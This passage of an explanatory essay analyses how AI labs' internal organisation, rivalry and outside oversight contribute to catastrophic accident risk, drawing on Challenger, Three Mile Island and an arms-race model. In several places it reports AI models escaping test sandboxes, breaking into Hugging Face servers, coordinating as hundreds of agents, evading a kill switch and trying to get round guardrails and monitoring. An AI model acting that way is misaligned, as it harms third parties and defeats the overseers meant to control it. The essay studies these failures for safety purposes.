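# Organisational sources of catastrophic accident risk in AI development: the labs' own organisation, their rivalry, and outside oversight

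## Who can cause or prevent an AI accident, and what it means to contribute most

In July 2026, several OpenAI models escaped the isolated computers on which the company was testing their hacking skills and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion, stopped it and made it public when OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its models had carried it out.

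An event like this has a technical side, such as the software flaws the models found, and an organisational one. Somebody decided how to isolate the models, how closely to watch them, and how soon to tell anyone outside the company about trouble. Investigators in aviation and other hazardous industries have long traced accidents to such decisions. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, describe the method as following a chain of causes from an organisation's practices down to an individual's error. In AI, the main organisations are the frontier labs, which train the most capable general-purpose models. People who agree that a serious accident could happen disagree about whether its main source would be the way a lab runs itself, pressure from competing labs, or the failure of outsiders to notice and stop problems.

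### Accidents, near misses and misuse

A serious accident is a large, unintended harm that an AI system causes during development, testing or use. A serious accident is catastrophic if the harm is society-wide or irreversible. A near miss is an event that could have become a serious accident but did little or no harm.

Official definitions classify events differently. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, a paper for the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy countries), reserve "AI incident" for events that do actual harm. Events that could plausibly lead to harm, including near misses, are "AI hazards". Under these definitions, one death is enough to make an incident serious, and a serious incident becomes an "AI disaster" when it disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope.

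The meaning of "catastrophic" varies far more. California's law on frontier AI (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025) sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than one billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. New York's law has the same definition, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses the word for risks that affect roughly 10% of the world's population, some 800 million people. Two experts who agree about AI could therefore put very different probabilities on a "catastrophe" because they define the word differently.

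An accident differs from misuse in that nobody wanted the harm. A criminal who gets a chatbot's help with a biological weapon is misusing it, even if the lab's safeguards were poor. The OECD definitions do not make this distinction, because they count intentional misuse as "use", so incident counts based on them mix the two. An accident can still be a risk that someone foresaw. If a lab switches off safeguards for a test, knowing that this is risky, and then loses control of the model, that is an accident. OpenAI deliberately reduced its models' safeguards in July to measure the most they could do, and its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) still describes dangerous actions "that no human directed". The distinction is less clear in some cases. If thieves steal a model and do damage with it, that is misuse, but the security staff who failed to keep the thieves out may also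 be responsible for stopping the model from escaping.

By these definitions, the Hugging Face intrusion was probably a near miss. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that the models ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. That is enough harm to property to count as an "incident" in the OECD's sense. The harm was not large, but models with that sort of access could have done much worse.

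The classification matters in practice because the law treats near misses differently from accidents. California obliges developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incidents", and many near misses would fit none of them. Three kinds apply only after someone has died or been injured, or after a catastrophic risk has turned into harm. The fourth can apply before anyone is hurt. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

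### Three layers

The people who can cause or prevent an accident fall into three layers. The internal layer is the teams, managers and board inside one lab. Researchers train the model, evaluation staff measure what it can do, and security staff build the isolated environment and respond to its alarms. Senior people then decide whether to continue the work and whether to release the model to the public. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group and a Safety and Security Committee take part in reviews under the Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities.

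The timing of approval matters because the model that did most of the damage in July was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. A check required only before public release would not have covered it. California's law requires a large developer's published safety framework to describe how it reviews its safeguards before extensive internal use as well as before release.

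Several parts of a lab can also contribute to the same accident. Ezell and colleagues describe a classification, used by aviation investigators, that sorts causes into four levels: unsafe acts, the preconditions for them, unsafe supervision, and organisational influences. In an invented example, an engineer commits an unsafe act by dismissing an alarm. The precondition is that the system raises forty false alarms a day. Her supervisor has let the test continue without repairing that fault, and the company has put its money into training instead of monitoring. All four levels lie within the internal layer, and an investigation that stopped at the engineer would miss most of the causes. A lab can also fail without anyone making a slip, when information doesn't reach the people who need it. By OpenAI's own account, one of its teams saw warning signs in late May that the leaders handling a security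 alert in early July did not know about.

The rival layer consists of the other labs. They neither work on the model nor vote on its release, and they affect the first lab only through its incentives and its knowledge. After the July incident OpenAI put strict controls on its infrastructure "at the cost of research velocity". How much a lost month matters depends on what competitors do with it. Race models describe this trade mathematically, with developers giving up safety for speed to arrive first. Grey and Segerie accordingly treat race dynamics as an amplifier that makes other risks likelier and more severe, rather than as a separate kind of risk. Rivals can also make a lab safer by sharing what they learn from their own failures, as OpenAI said it wanted to do by publishing its technical report on the incident, or by agreeing to slow down together. A lab can also have a disaster without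 any competitors. AI Safety Book's *Organizational Risks* gives the Challenger space shuttle and Chernobyl as examples of catastrophe without competitive pressure or malice.

The outside layer consists of evaluators, auditors, government institutes, regulators, insurers, courts and the press. Their powers differ greatly. An evaluator usually works by invitation. For example, two staff members of METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, and a contractor for Redwood Research, another safety group, investigated the July incident at OpenAI's request, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They could publish their findings but had no authority to order anything.

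Public authorities have more power, but it is mostly a right to be informed. Under the California law, a developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must inform an appropriate authority within 24 hours. A large developer must also send the Office a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it specifies. None of these rules requires a developer to get the state's permission before a release. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives a new office in the state's financial regulator the authority to write rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. At the federal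 level, Tam found mostly voluntary arrangements (*United States*). Bills in Congress would require evaluation before release and add mechanisms to suspend dangerous systems, but none had become law by late November 2026.

Other governments are moving towards inspection. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that the European Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Australia announced in November 2026 that it would legislate for independent evaluation and rapid notification of incidents, both backed by a new regulator and penalties. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that no draft bill exists yet, and that a government review published the same day recommended exploring protections for people who report near misses. Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026)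 reports that the British government has proposed a clause that would let it inspect AI companies and test their systems. Because oversight powers in much of the world are still only planned, it is hard to judge from the record what strong outside oversight would achieve.

### A question about what would have happened otherwise

A layer contributed to an accident if the accident would have been less likely had that layer been different. Deciding which layer contributed most means imagining a change to each one and comparing the results, so the answer depends on which changes we imagine. A small calculation, using only invented figures, makes this clearer.

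Suppose that each year there is a 15% chance that a lab's model does something dangerous. The lab's own staff miss 40% of such actions, in the sense that they fail to stop them in time. Outsiders miss 50% of whatever the insiders have missed. An accident needs the dangerous action and both misses, so the yearly risk is the product of the three numbers:

0.15 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.03, or 3%.

Rivalry has no separate term in this product because rivals affect the risk only through the lab. Suppose that without rivals the lab would train less recklessly, reducing the chance of a dangerous action to 10%, and would give its staff more time to check, reducing the chance that they miss it to 20%. The table compares this case with one in which the insiders improve and one in which the outsiders improve.

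| Imagined world | Dangerous action | Insiders miss | Outsiders miss, of the rest | Accident risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As things are | 15% | 40% | 50% | 3% |
| No rivalry | 10% | 20% | 50% | 1% |
| Much better insiders | 15% | 10% | 50% | 0.75% |
| Much better outsiders | 15% | 40% | 10% | 0.6% |

Ending rivalry alone would cut the risk by 2 percentage points, better insiders alone by 2.25, and better outsiders alone by 2.4. These reductions add up to 6.65 points, more than twice the total risk of 3, because each change would prevent most of the accidents, and largely the same ones, so the sum counts many accidents more than once. The layers therefore have no fixed shares of the risk. A statement such as "competition accounts for 60% of the risk" has no meaning in this example without an account of what else stays the same.

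The order of the remedies matters for the same reason. Ending rivalry first lowers the risk by 2 percentage points, but ending it after the outsiders have improved lowers the risk by only 0.4 points, from 0.6% to 0.2%. An advocate of outside regulation and an advocate of a truce between labs can therefore each assume that their own remedy is already in place and show that the other's adds little.

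The table's ranking, with outsiders at the top, comes entirely from the assumed sizes of the improvements. The better outsiders miss a fifth as much as before and the better insiders a quarter as much, while the end of rivalry divides the product by three. If the outsiders could only get their misses down to 25%, the risk would be 1.5% and they would drop to last place. So a dispute about the main source of accidents is in good part a dispute about how far anyone can change each number and what that would require, and evidence can bear on both questions.

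The layers also affect one another, which multiplying fixed miss rates doesn't capture. Staff who expect an outside inspection may check their own work more carefully. If excellent outside inspection lowers the insiders' miss rate from 40% to 30% in this way, the risk is 0.45% instead of 0.6%. But staff may just as easily relax because they expect someone else to catch the problem. If the insiders then miss 60%, the risk is 0.9% with the same outsiders, and improving the insiders would have been the better choice.

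### When one fault defeats two safeguards

The calculation so far rests on the generous assumption that outsiders are no worse at catching what insiders have missed than at catching anything else. Often they will be worse, because one fault can defeat several safeguards at once, which is called a common-cause failure. For example, if a lab keeps poor records of what its models do, its own staff can overlook a dangerous action, and so can a visiting evaluator who reads the same records.

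Suppose that for this reason the outsiders miss 75% of the dangerous actions that the insiders miss. The risk is now 0.15 × 0.40 × 0.75, or 4.5%, up from 3%. Yet the outsiders' overall record may look no worse. If they miss only a third of the dangerous actions that the insiders catch, they still miss 50% of all dangerous actions, the same as before (0.4 × 75% plus 0.6 × 33%). A regulator who looked only at that overall rate would see no change, even though the outsiders now mostly catch actions that the lab would have stopped anyway.

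For security within a lab, OpenAI's technical report on the July incident calls for several overlapping, independent controls, so that an attacker has to defeat all of them at once. Independence between a lab and its outside assessors is harder to arrange, because most of the evidence is inside the lab. Ezell and colleagues point out that public databases of AI incidents usually lack sensitive material such as an agent's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces as it works. Even invited investigators see only what their brief covers. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July.

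However, two teams can miss the same danger without sharing a fault. Some dangers are hard for anyone to see, so even two excellent and wholly separate teams would tend to miss the same ones. If poor records are the cause, giving the outsiders their own source of information could bring the risk in the example back from 4.5% to 3% without improving anyone's general skill, but this would not help if the danger is simply subtle. A shared fault also makes it hard to blame a single layer, because the lab kept the bad records but the missed warning also counts as the outsiders' failure.

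## The case that the lab's own organisation is the main source

Every outside influence on an AI accident acts through the lab where the accident happens. A competitor can make a manager impatient, but the manager decides whether to shorten a test, and an inspector can usually read only what the lab's staff recorded. People who see the lab's own organisation as the main source of risk conclude that a well-run lab could cope even if its rivals rushed and nobody inspected it, but that a truce between labs or outside inspection could do little for a badly run one. They draw mostly on sociologists who have studied how competent people in well-meaning organisations came to cause disasters.

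### A resignation from OpenAI

On 3 October 2026 The Atlantic published David Robinson's essay *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*. According to The Straits Times' *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants*, Robinson had spent three and a half years at the company, where he oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches and led the drafting of the Preparedness Framework.

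Robinson criticises what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases a system, watches for trouble, and strengthens the safeguards when trouble appears. In an interview for WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he said that this had worked well for chatbots, but he thought the company was nowhere near the rigour required for agents, which take actions in the world. In the essay, he writes that his former colleagues "are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices" (quoted in Drudge Retort's *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*), and he doesn't accuse anyone of malice or stupidity.

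Robinson wrote that the time for trial and error is over if capabilities are growing so fast that companies can no longer rely on learning from their mistakes afterwards. Several headlines omitted the condition, but Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* quotes his sentence as beginning "If this is the situation". He stated unconditionally that the present method "guarantees periodic failures".

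He wants labs to work more like nuclear power stations or busy airports. If a tired mechanic ticks the wrong box before a flight, other checks catch the error, but AI labs don't yet have comparable checks. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reports calls for AI companies to use the safety expertise of other industries, and for new science to ensure that models choose safely when nobody is looking, before anyone builds significantly more capable systems. OpenAI answered that it works with more outside evaluators, monitors its models in real time, and pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

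Robinson is a single witness, though he saw the safety evidence for a dozen launches. His account also allows for other causes. He thinks the companies in general are too careless, and a fault that all the labs share may come from something outside any one of them, such as their race with one another. He also told WBOI's interviewer that government could make redundancy an expectation.

### Normal accidents

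The American sociologist Charles Perrow concluded from an accident at a nuclear plant that in some systems even good organisation cannot prevent accidents. This makes the nuclear industry an awkward model for anyone who hopes to prevent them that way.

In March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and part of the reactor's core melted. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes operators who faced contradictory readings and could not work out what was happening inside the reactor at the time. Their training had prepared them for the faults that people expected, but the combination they faced was new.

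Perrow, in *Normal Accidents* (1984), traced such events to two properties of a system. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or quickly understand. Tight coupling means that steps follow one another quickly in a fixed order, with little slack and no chance to stop the process and think. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department can wait a few days. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear plant has both properties, and Perrow argued that in such a plant small faults will sooner or later combine into an accident, however carefully people run it. By "normal" he meant that such accidents follow from the design of the system, even if they are rare.

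Managers also have reason to handle the two properties in conflicting ways. Complexity is a reason to leave decisions to the people on the spot, who can investigate and improvise, but tight coupling leaves no time for improvising, which is a reason to drill everyone in central instructions.

The same two tests can be applied to a lab's computers. Suppose a lab runs a thousand agents at once on a cluster, a large group of linked machines, with each agent working on its own copy of a task. The system is simple on paper because every agent works alone, but the agents may share a network, a store of software packages and the program that scores their work. If all of them can write to one shared folder, there are 499,500 pairs of agents that can affect each other, and nobody designed any of those connections. Staff see them only through logs, much as the operators at Three Mile Island saw their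 reactor only through gauges.

Unlike a valve, an agent that is trying to finish its task may also look for a way round a barrier, which makes an unplanned path more likely to come into use. Perrow had no reason to consider this difference. According to Asianet Newsable, hundreds of agents coordinated with one another in the July incident at Hugging Face. The cluster is therefore complex by Perrow's first test.

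The second test has a less clear result. If each of the thousand agents acts once every ten seconds, they take 60,000 actions in the ten minutes an engineer might need to understand an alarm. But she can stop the cluster. A reactor goes on producing heat after its operators shut it down, while halted agents do nothing, and the lab loses only time and money. The coupling inside the cluster is therefore looser than in a reactor. It tightens once the agents reach other people's machines, because halting them doesn't undo any copying or deletion of data they have already done there. All this assumes that the shutdown works. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* mentions a later incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent.

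A lab has more control over its position on Perrow's chart than a nuclear plant does. It can cut the network connection, run fewer agents at once or delay every external action by an hour. These are organisational decisions, and an accident that is "normal" under one arrangement might be nearly impossible under another.

Perrow's theory only partly supports the case against the labs' organisation. He thought that society should give up some technologies, such as nuclear power, because better management would not make them safe enough. If clusters of agents belonged in that class whatever their design, a very well run lab would have nearly as many accidents as a badly run one.

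The theory also complicates Robinson's call for redundancy, since every extra safeguard is another part that can interact with the rest. For example, redundant control modules protect a spacecraft only as long as they can agree on what the sensors are reading. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes a space shuttle mission in which a crack in a sensor circuit made one electronic component behave like a different one, and each control module then interpreted the sensors differently.

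### How engineers got used to a warning sign

Perrow explains accidents that surprise everybody, but in many disasters somebody had known of the danger for years. Barry Turner, a British sociologist, called such disasters "failures of foresight" in *Man-Made Disasters* (1978). He described an incubation period in which events that contradict an organisation's beliefs about its hazards pile up without changing those beliefs. One of his cases was Aberfan, the Welsh village where a heap of coal waste slid onto a school and houses in 1966 and killed 144 people. Local officials had written to the National Coal Board about the danger three years earlier, but the Board's experts gave little weight to outsiders' worries.

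In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the American sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that the normalisation of deviance leads people to discount warnings they can clearly see. People depart from a safety rule, nothing bad happens, and the departure gradually becomes normal.

The space shuttle's booster rockets were built in segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints between them against hot gas. In the original design, the gas was never supposed to reach the rings. On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, it eroded one. Engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, calculated that a ring could survive more erosion than that and judged the risk acceptable. After that, they treated erosion within this margin as expected. When later flights brought worse damage, they repeated the analysis and accepted more. In January 1985, on the coldest launch so far,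 gas blew past a primary ring and left soot behind it. That spring, a primary ring failed altogether in one joint, and the gas began to erode the backup. NASA then put a formal constraint on further launches, but waived it before each flight that followed.

On the evening of 27 January 1986, the forecast for Challenger's launch the next morning was below freezing. In a teleconference, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the booster joints were at 53°F (12°C) or warmer, the temperature of the coldest earlier flight. NASA's booster managers objected that the data didn't show that cold caused the joint damage, since a flight at 75°F had also had damage. Thiokol's staff left the call to confer. A senior executive told the head of engineering to think like a manager, and the company then recommended launching. The officials who made the final decision never heard about the disagreement.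 Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven astronauts died.

According to Barkett and colleagues' summary of Vaughan, the people who approved the Challenger launch were competent and sincerely believed it was safe, because for years their organisation had given them information that supported the belief. Vaughan rejected the view that managers had gambled with lives to keep a schedule. The schedule affected them less directly. Engineers had once needed to show that a flight was safe, but by January 1986 those who wanted a delay had to show that it was dangerous, and they had only patchy data.

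If Vaughan is right, neither removing reckless people nor adding another rule would prevent the next disaster. NASA's staff gradually came to accept more risk while following their procedures.

### Four mechanisms, and the evidence for them in AI labs

Barkett and colleagues apply this argument to the frontier labs. They find four mechanisms in the literature on organisational failure and illustrate them with Challenger, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. They claim that all four now operate together in AI development.

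| Mechanism | In the earlier disasters | Claim about AI labs |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure: deadlines make safety work look like friction | Shuttle launches had slipped repeatedly, and the advocates of delay had to prove danger | An evaluation that might delay a release threatens a lab's competitive position |
| False assurance: people take the absence of disaster for evidence of safety | Each flight that survived O-ring damage made the next approval easier | Each model released without catastrophe makes stricter standards for the next one harder to argue for |
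| Structural secrecy: the division of labour keeps information from those who need it | At Three Mile Island, operators dealt with anomalies informally and did not report them systematically | Safety researchers' concerns may not reach or influence decisions about release |
| Erosion of independent oversight: overseers come to rely on those they oversee | Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX for the regulator | Labs define, conduct and enforce their own safety policies |

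The support for these claims is uneven. There is little doubt that competition puts pressure on labs. The stronger claim, that the burden of proof inside them has shifted just as it did at NASA, is an analogy. It rests on a mathematical race model and general writing about AI strategy, neither of which is based on observing a lab at work. The closest thing to direct evidence is testimony. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reports that Jan Leike resigned in May 2024 as OpenAI's head of alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. In an essay that appeared after the paper, Robinson blames the recent mistakes on "the speed and flexibility with which people operate", as quoted in The Straits Times.

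Barkett and colleagues cite resignations as a group, though, and counting them can mislead because people resign for different reasons. Tech Brew's (2026) round-up of departures in February 2026 includes a researcher named Sharma, who wrote of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most", and Zoë Hitzig, who left OpenAI because it was putting advertisements into ChatGPT. Hitzig's departure is weak evidence of how a lab handles a dangerous model, even if she is right about advertising.

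There is good evidence that AI systems can pass their tests and still behave in worrying ways that the tests weren't built to detect. There is much less evidence about what the labs concluded when their systems passed. The July incident proved that the models could escape, but to call it a case of false assurance, we would need to know that staff had trusted the isolation because it had held before. Robinson's history of iterative deployment is closer to an example of false assurance, since by his account a method that had succeeded with chatbots stayed in use for agents.

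Barkett and colleagues also cite the resignations as evidence of structural secrecy, but the fit is poor. A head of alignment who quits because his superiors put products first has presumably told them what he thinks. They overruled him, which is a different failure from not hearing him and needs a different remedy. Better evidence is that one OpenAI team saw warning signs in May that were unknown to the leaders who handled July's security alert.

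The self-policing in the table's last row is publicly documented, since the labs write and publish their own safety policies. "Erosion" is an odd word for it, because frontier labs have never had a regulator like America's aviation regulator, which had authority over Boeing for decades before it came to rely on Boeing's own staff.

A similar doubt applies to the idea of normalised deviance, which needs a norm to deviate from. NASA had a design standard under which gas should not touch the rings. OpenAI, however, had declared iterative deployment as its method, so the practice did not depart from the company's rules. Barkett and colleagues reply that in a young industry with no mature standard, practices that would otherwise look deviant become the standard. They may be right, but then Turner describes the labs better than Vaughan does, because the problem is a belief about the hazard that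 was reasonable when people formed it but is now out of date because the hazard has grown.

The paper acknowledges that "consistency is not proof", and that resignations and rewritten safety policies could equally come from organisations that are learning under difficult conditions. It also concedes that AI researchers know far more about these dangers than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage. It argues that this awareness will not help while organisational structures stay the same, but admits that this is easier to assert than to check.

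They propose a way to tell learning from drift. A lab's successive safety policies are public, so a researcher could classify every change as stricter or looser and note what preceded it. A change would suggest learning if it followed new safety findings, and drift if it followed a rival's move. Kroll and colleagues describe a bad revision in banking. Risk staff at Silicon Valley Bank ran a stress test that showed the bank was vulnerable to rising interest rates, and they responded by changing assumptions in the risk model. About two and a half years later, losses linked to rising rates set off the run that destroyed the bank. Classifying policy changes would provide a count where there is now only an analogy, but the method would sometimes be hard to apply to AI, because a rival's powerful new model is both a competitive event and a piece of safety information.

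### Organisations with very few accidents

Perrow argued that accidents in some systems are inevitable, but other researchers studied organisations that seemed to avoid them. From the 1980s, Todd La Porte and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant, and their work gave rise to the theory of high-reliability organisations. On a carrier, a young crew with constant turnover lands jets on a moving deck every minute or so. Officers give the orders in quiet periods, but when the pace rises, decisions pass to whoever knows most about the problem, regardless of rank. The hierarchy returns afterwards. The crew thus combines central discipline with local judgement, which Perrow thought contradictory.

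The management scholars Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later described the habits of mind that such organisations share. The best known is a "preoccupation with failure", which Kroll and colleagues explain as treating anomalies and near misses as information about the state of the system. Such organisations also value maintenance, and when they investigate failures they put improving the system ahead of assigning blame. La Porte and Paula Consolini observed in 1991 that these organisations cannot depend on trial and error for their worst hazards, because the first serious error might be the last trial. Robinson makes nearly the same point in criticising OpenAI.

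This optimistic theory gives more reason than Perrow's to call the lab's own organisation the main source of accidents. If reorganising a dangerous operation can make it safe, then the lack of such reorganisation explains a good deal of the accident risk.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested the two theories against each other in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose American nuclear weapons as a hard case for Perrow's theory, since the armed forces had money, discipline and every reason to be careful, and had never had an accidental nuclear explosion. In the archives he found many close calls. On 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air defence centre in Minnesota shot at what turned out to be a bear climbing the fence, and set off the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring caused the alarm to sound as the order for nuclear-armed fighters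 to take off, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them.

Other cases involved the safeguards themselves. The Air Force kept a bomber circling near its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland, so that the crew could report whether a loss of contact with the base meant an attack or a broken line. In 1968 a bomber on this duty crashed near the base with four nuclear bombs on board. A nuclear explosion there would have looked like the attack the crew were supposed to confirm or rule out.

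Sagan concluded that the history fitted Perrow's theory better. He also found that the organisations learned less from their close calls than they could have, because people whose careers depended on a good record described failures as successes or kept them quiet. His opponents can reply that no weapon exploded by accident in all those years, and that in Wisconsin a man there noticed the mistake and corrected it, as high-reliability organisations train people to do.

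A more practical difficulty for AI labs is that they change the hazard every time they train a new model, whereas carrier crews repeat one operation thousands of times with equipment they know well. The number of anomalies is also a problem. Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents, including attempts to get round guardrails and evade monitoring. A preoccupation with failure would mean taking each of them seriously. According to Barkett and colleagues, the operators at Three Mile Island gradually came to rely on informal fixes because no organisation could treat every anomaly as a potential crisis.

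Nor can a lab simply adopt the culture of a carrier. Kroll and colleagues, who write about harm from AI systems in use and reject speculation about AI as a disaster in itself, warn against treating culture like an operating system that engineers install. A culture grows out of who has power and what gets rewarded, and the visible practices can survive without it. A lab could appoint an official critic, for instance, but in experiments a devil's advocate has little effect when the others know that the dissent is only a role. Documentation can turn into a ritual in the same way. Even a strong safety programme gives way under enough pressure. The US Navy has lost one submarine covered by its SUBSAFE programme for hull safety, by Kroll and colleagues' account. This was the USS *Scorpion*, which sank in 1968 after the Navy had cut safety-critical work from its overhaul to get it back to sea sooner.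 (Experts still dispute the cause of the sinking.)

Software companies have nevertheless built something like a reliability culture for the single purpose of keeping their services running. Under a practice called site reliability engineering, a team might promise that a service will work 99.9% of the time. That allows about 43 minutes of failure in a 30-day month, which is called the "error budget". If outages use it up, the team delays new features. Managers can override this rule, but the practice deliberately makes that difficult. Kroll and colleagues attribute its success to leaders who commit themselves before they know which launch they will have to delay. Companies also have a commercial reason to keep the promise, because outages lose them customers. Companies get no such monthly feedback on catastrophic accidents, and an error budget cannot work for an event that must not happen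 even once. Kroll and colleagues accept that where safety conflicts with a company's interests, the pressure has to come from outside the company.

### How often drift ends in disaster

Challenger, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX are famous because they went wrong. Barkett and colleagues chose them for their exhaustive records, which organisations that have not had a disaster rarely share. The cases show how drift works but, as they acknowledge, not how often it ends in failure, which is a serious gap in the argument.

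In a hypothetical group of 1,000 organisations with hazardous technology, ten have a disaster, and investigators find that standards had drifted in nine of the ten. If 600 of the 1,000 had drifted, the disaster rate is 1.5% with drift (9 in 600) and 0.25% without it (1 in 400), so drift makes disaster six times as likely. But if 900 had drifted, the rate is 1% in both groups and drift makes no difference. The findings of the ten investigations would be the same in either case. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher would also have to study the organisations that had no disaster and find out how many of them had drifted.

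The engineers in the Challenger teleconference made a similar mistake. They looked only at the flights with damaged O-rings, which had taken place in both cold and warm weather, and could not demonstrate a pattern. When the presidential commission that investigated the disaster added the flights without damage, it found that O-rings had been damaged on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all four flights at 63°F or below.

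Research on drift still lacks the comparison cases needed to show how much drift raises the risk of an accident. Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail, which found signs of normalised deviance in every one of these industries. They take this as support, and it does show that the phenomenon isn't peculiar to NASA. But the review would also be expected to find this if nearly every organisation drifts and most of them avoid disaster. The studies of high-reliability organisations have the opposite bias, because La Porte's group picked organisations with good records, some of which may have been lucky. Sagan did better than either by counting the close calls of an organisation that had avoided disaster, but he had no second, more careless nuclear force to compare it with.

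The shuttle programme gives a rough idea of how often an organisation that has drifted suffers a disaster. NASA lost Columbia in 2003 after it had come to accept another kind of damage, from foam that broke off the fuel tank during launch, and investigators recognised the pattern Vaughan had described. Together with Challenger, that made two losses in 135 flights, or about one in 68. This rate can't be applied to an AI lab, where nobody has settled what would count as one flight, but it suggests how to read the objection. Drift usually ends without an accident, and a society may accept a one in 68 chance of an accident that kills seven people, but it could hardly accept those odds for a catastrophe.

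## The case that competition between labs is the main source

Even a lab that corrected every fault sociologists found at NASA would have to decide how long to test a new model while a competitor prepares its own. People who see rivalry as the main source of accidents expect labs to get this decision wrong even where managers are honest and warnings reach the lab's leaders. They rely mostly on game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

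Suppose a careful lab has finished a model. Its staff estimate a 2% chance of a serious accident if they release it now and a 1% chance if they test it for three more months. A less careful rival will release a similar model next month, with a 3% chance of an accident. If the careful lab waits, customers go to the rival and the world faces the 3% risk anyway. If it releases now and the rival's model finds no buyers, the world faces a 2% risk. Releasing early therefore looks better for the lab's revenue and even for public safety. But the rival's managers may also believe that their lab is the more careful one and reason the same way. Each lab's hurry then gives the other a reason to release sooner, even though nobody at either lab has hidden a warning or misread the evidence.

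A lab that resists competitive pressure alone may also lose the money and staff that give it influence over how AI develops. On this view, reform inside one lab lasts only if its rivals reform too.

### A race in which safety costs points

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) turned this reasoning into a simple model in *Racing to the Precipice*, which later work on AI races regularly cites. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which measures how good it is at the work, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

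Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whichever team causes the disaster. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The model's prediction is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team could gain by departing alone. When all the teams know one another's capabilities, only the two best matter. Call the leader's advantage in capability Δ and its safety level s. The runner-up can overtake by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. Its AI would then succeed with about that probability, so overtaking is worth about s − Δ. Staying behind is worth s(1 − e), because the leader succeeds with probability s. The runner-up is content to stay behind as long as

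s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), or, more simply, s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, the highest level that won't tempt the runner-up to overtake. The risk of disaster is then 1 − Δ/e. If Δ/e is more than 1, the leader takes full precautions.

| Lead (Δ) | Disaster risk at enmity 1 | Disaster risk at enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow: 0.1 | 90% | 80% |
| Middling: 0.4 | 60% | 20% |
| Wide: 0.8 | 20% | 0% |

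The most capable team wins in all six cases, as it would if every team took full precautions, so the race changes only how dangerous the AI is.

### More teams, more enmity, more information

To find the average risk, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random from the range between 0 and a number µ. If µ is large, teams differ a lot in capability, so a team gains little by cutting corners. If µ is small, capability hardly matters and the team that cuts the most corners has a good chance of winning.

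They then vary whether teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. In the first case, each of the n teams has a one in n chance of winning. If a team lowers its safety level, s, slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. The cut also makes a disaster slightly more likely in the one case in n where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at a safety level of µ/(en). The table applies the model's formulas to five examples.

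| Spread of skill (µ) | Enmity | Teams | Risk: no capabilities known | Risk: own capability known | Risk: all capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
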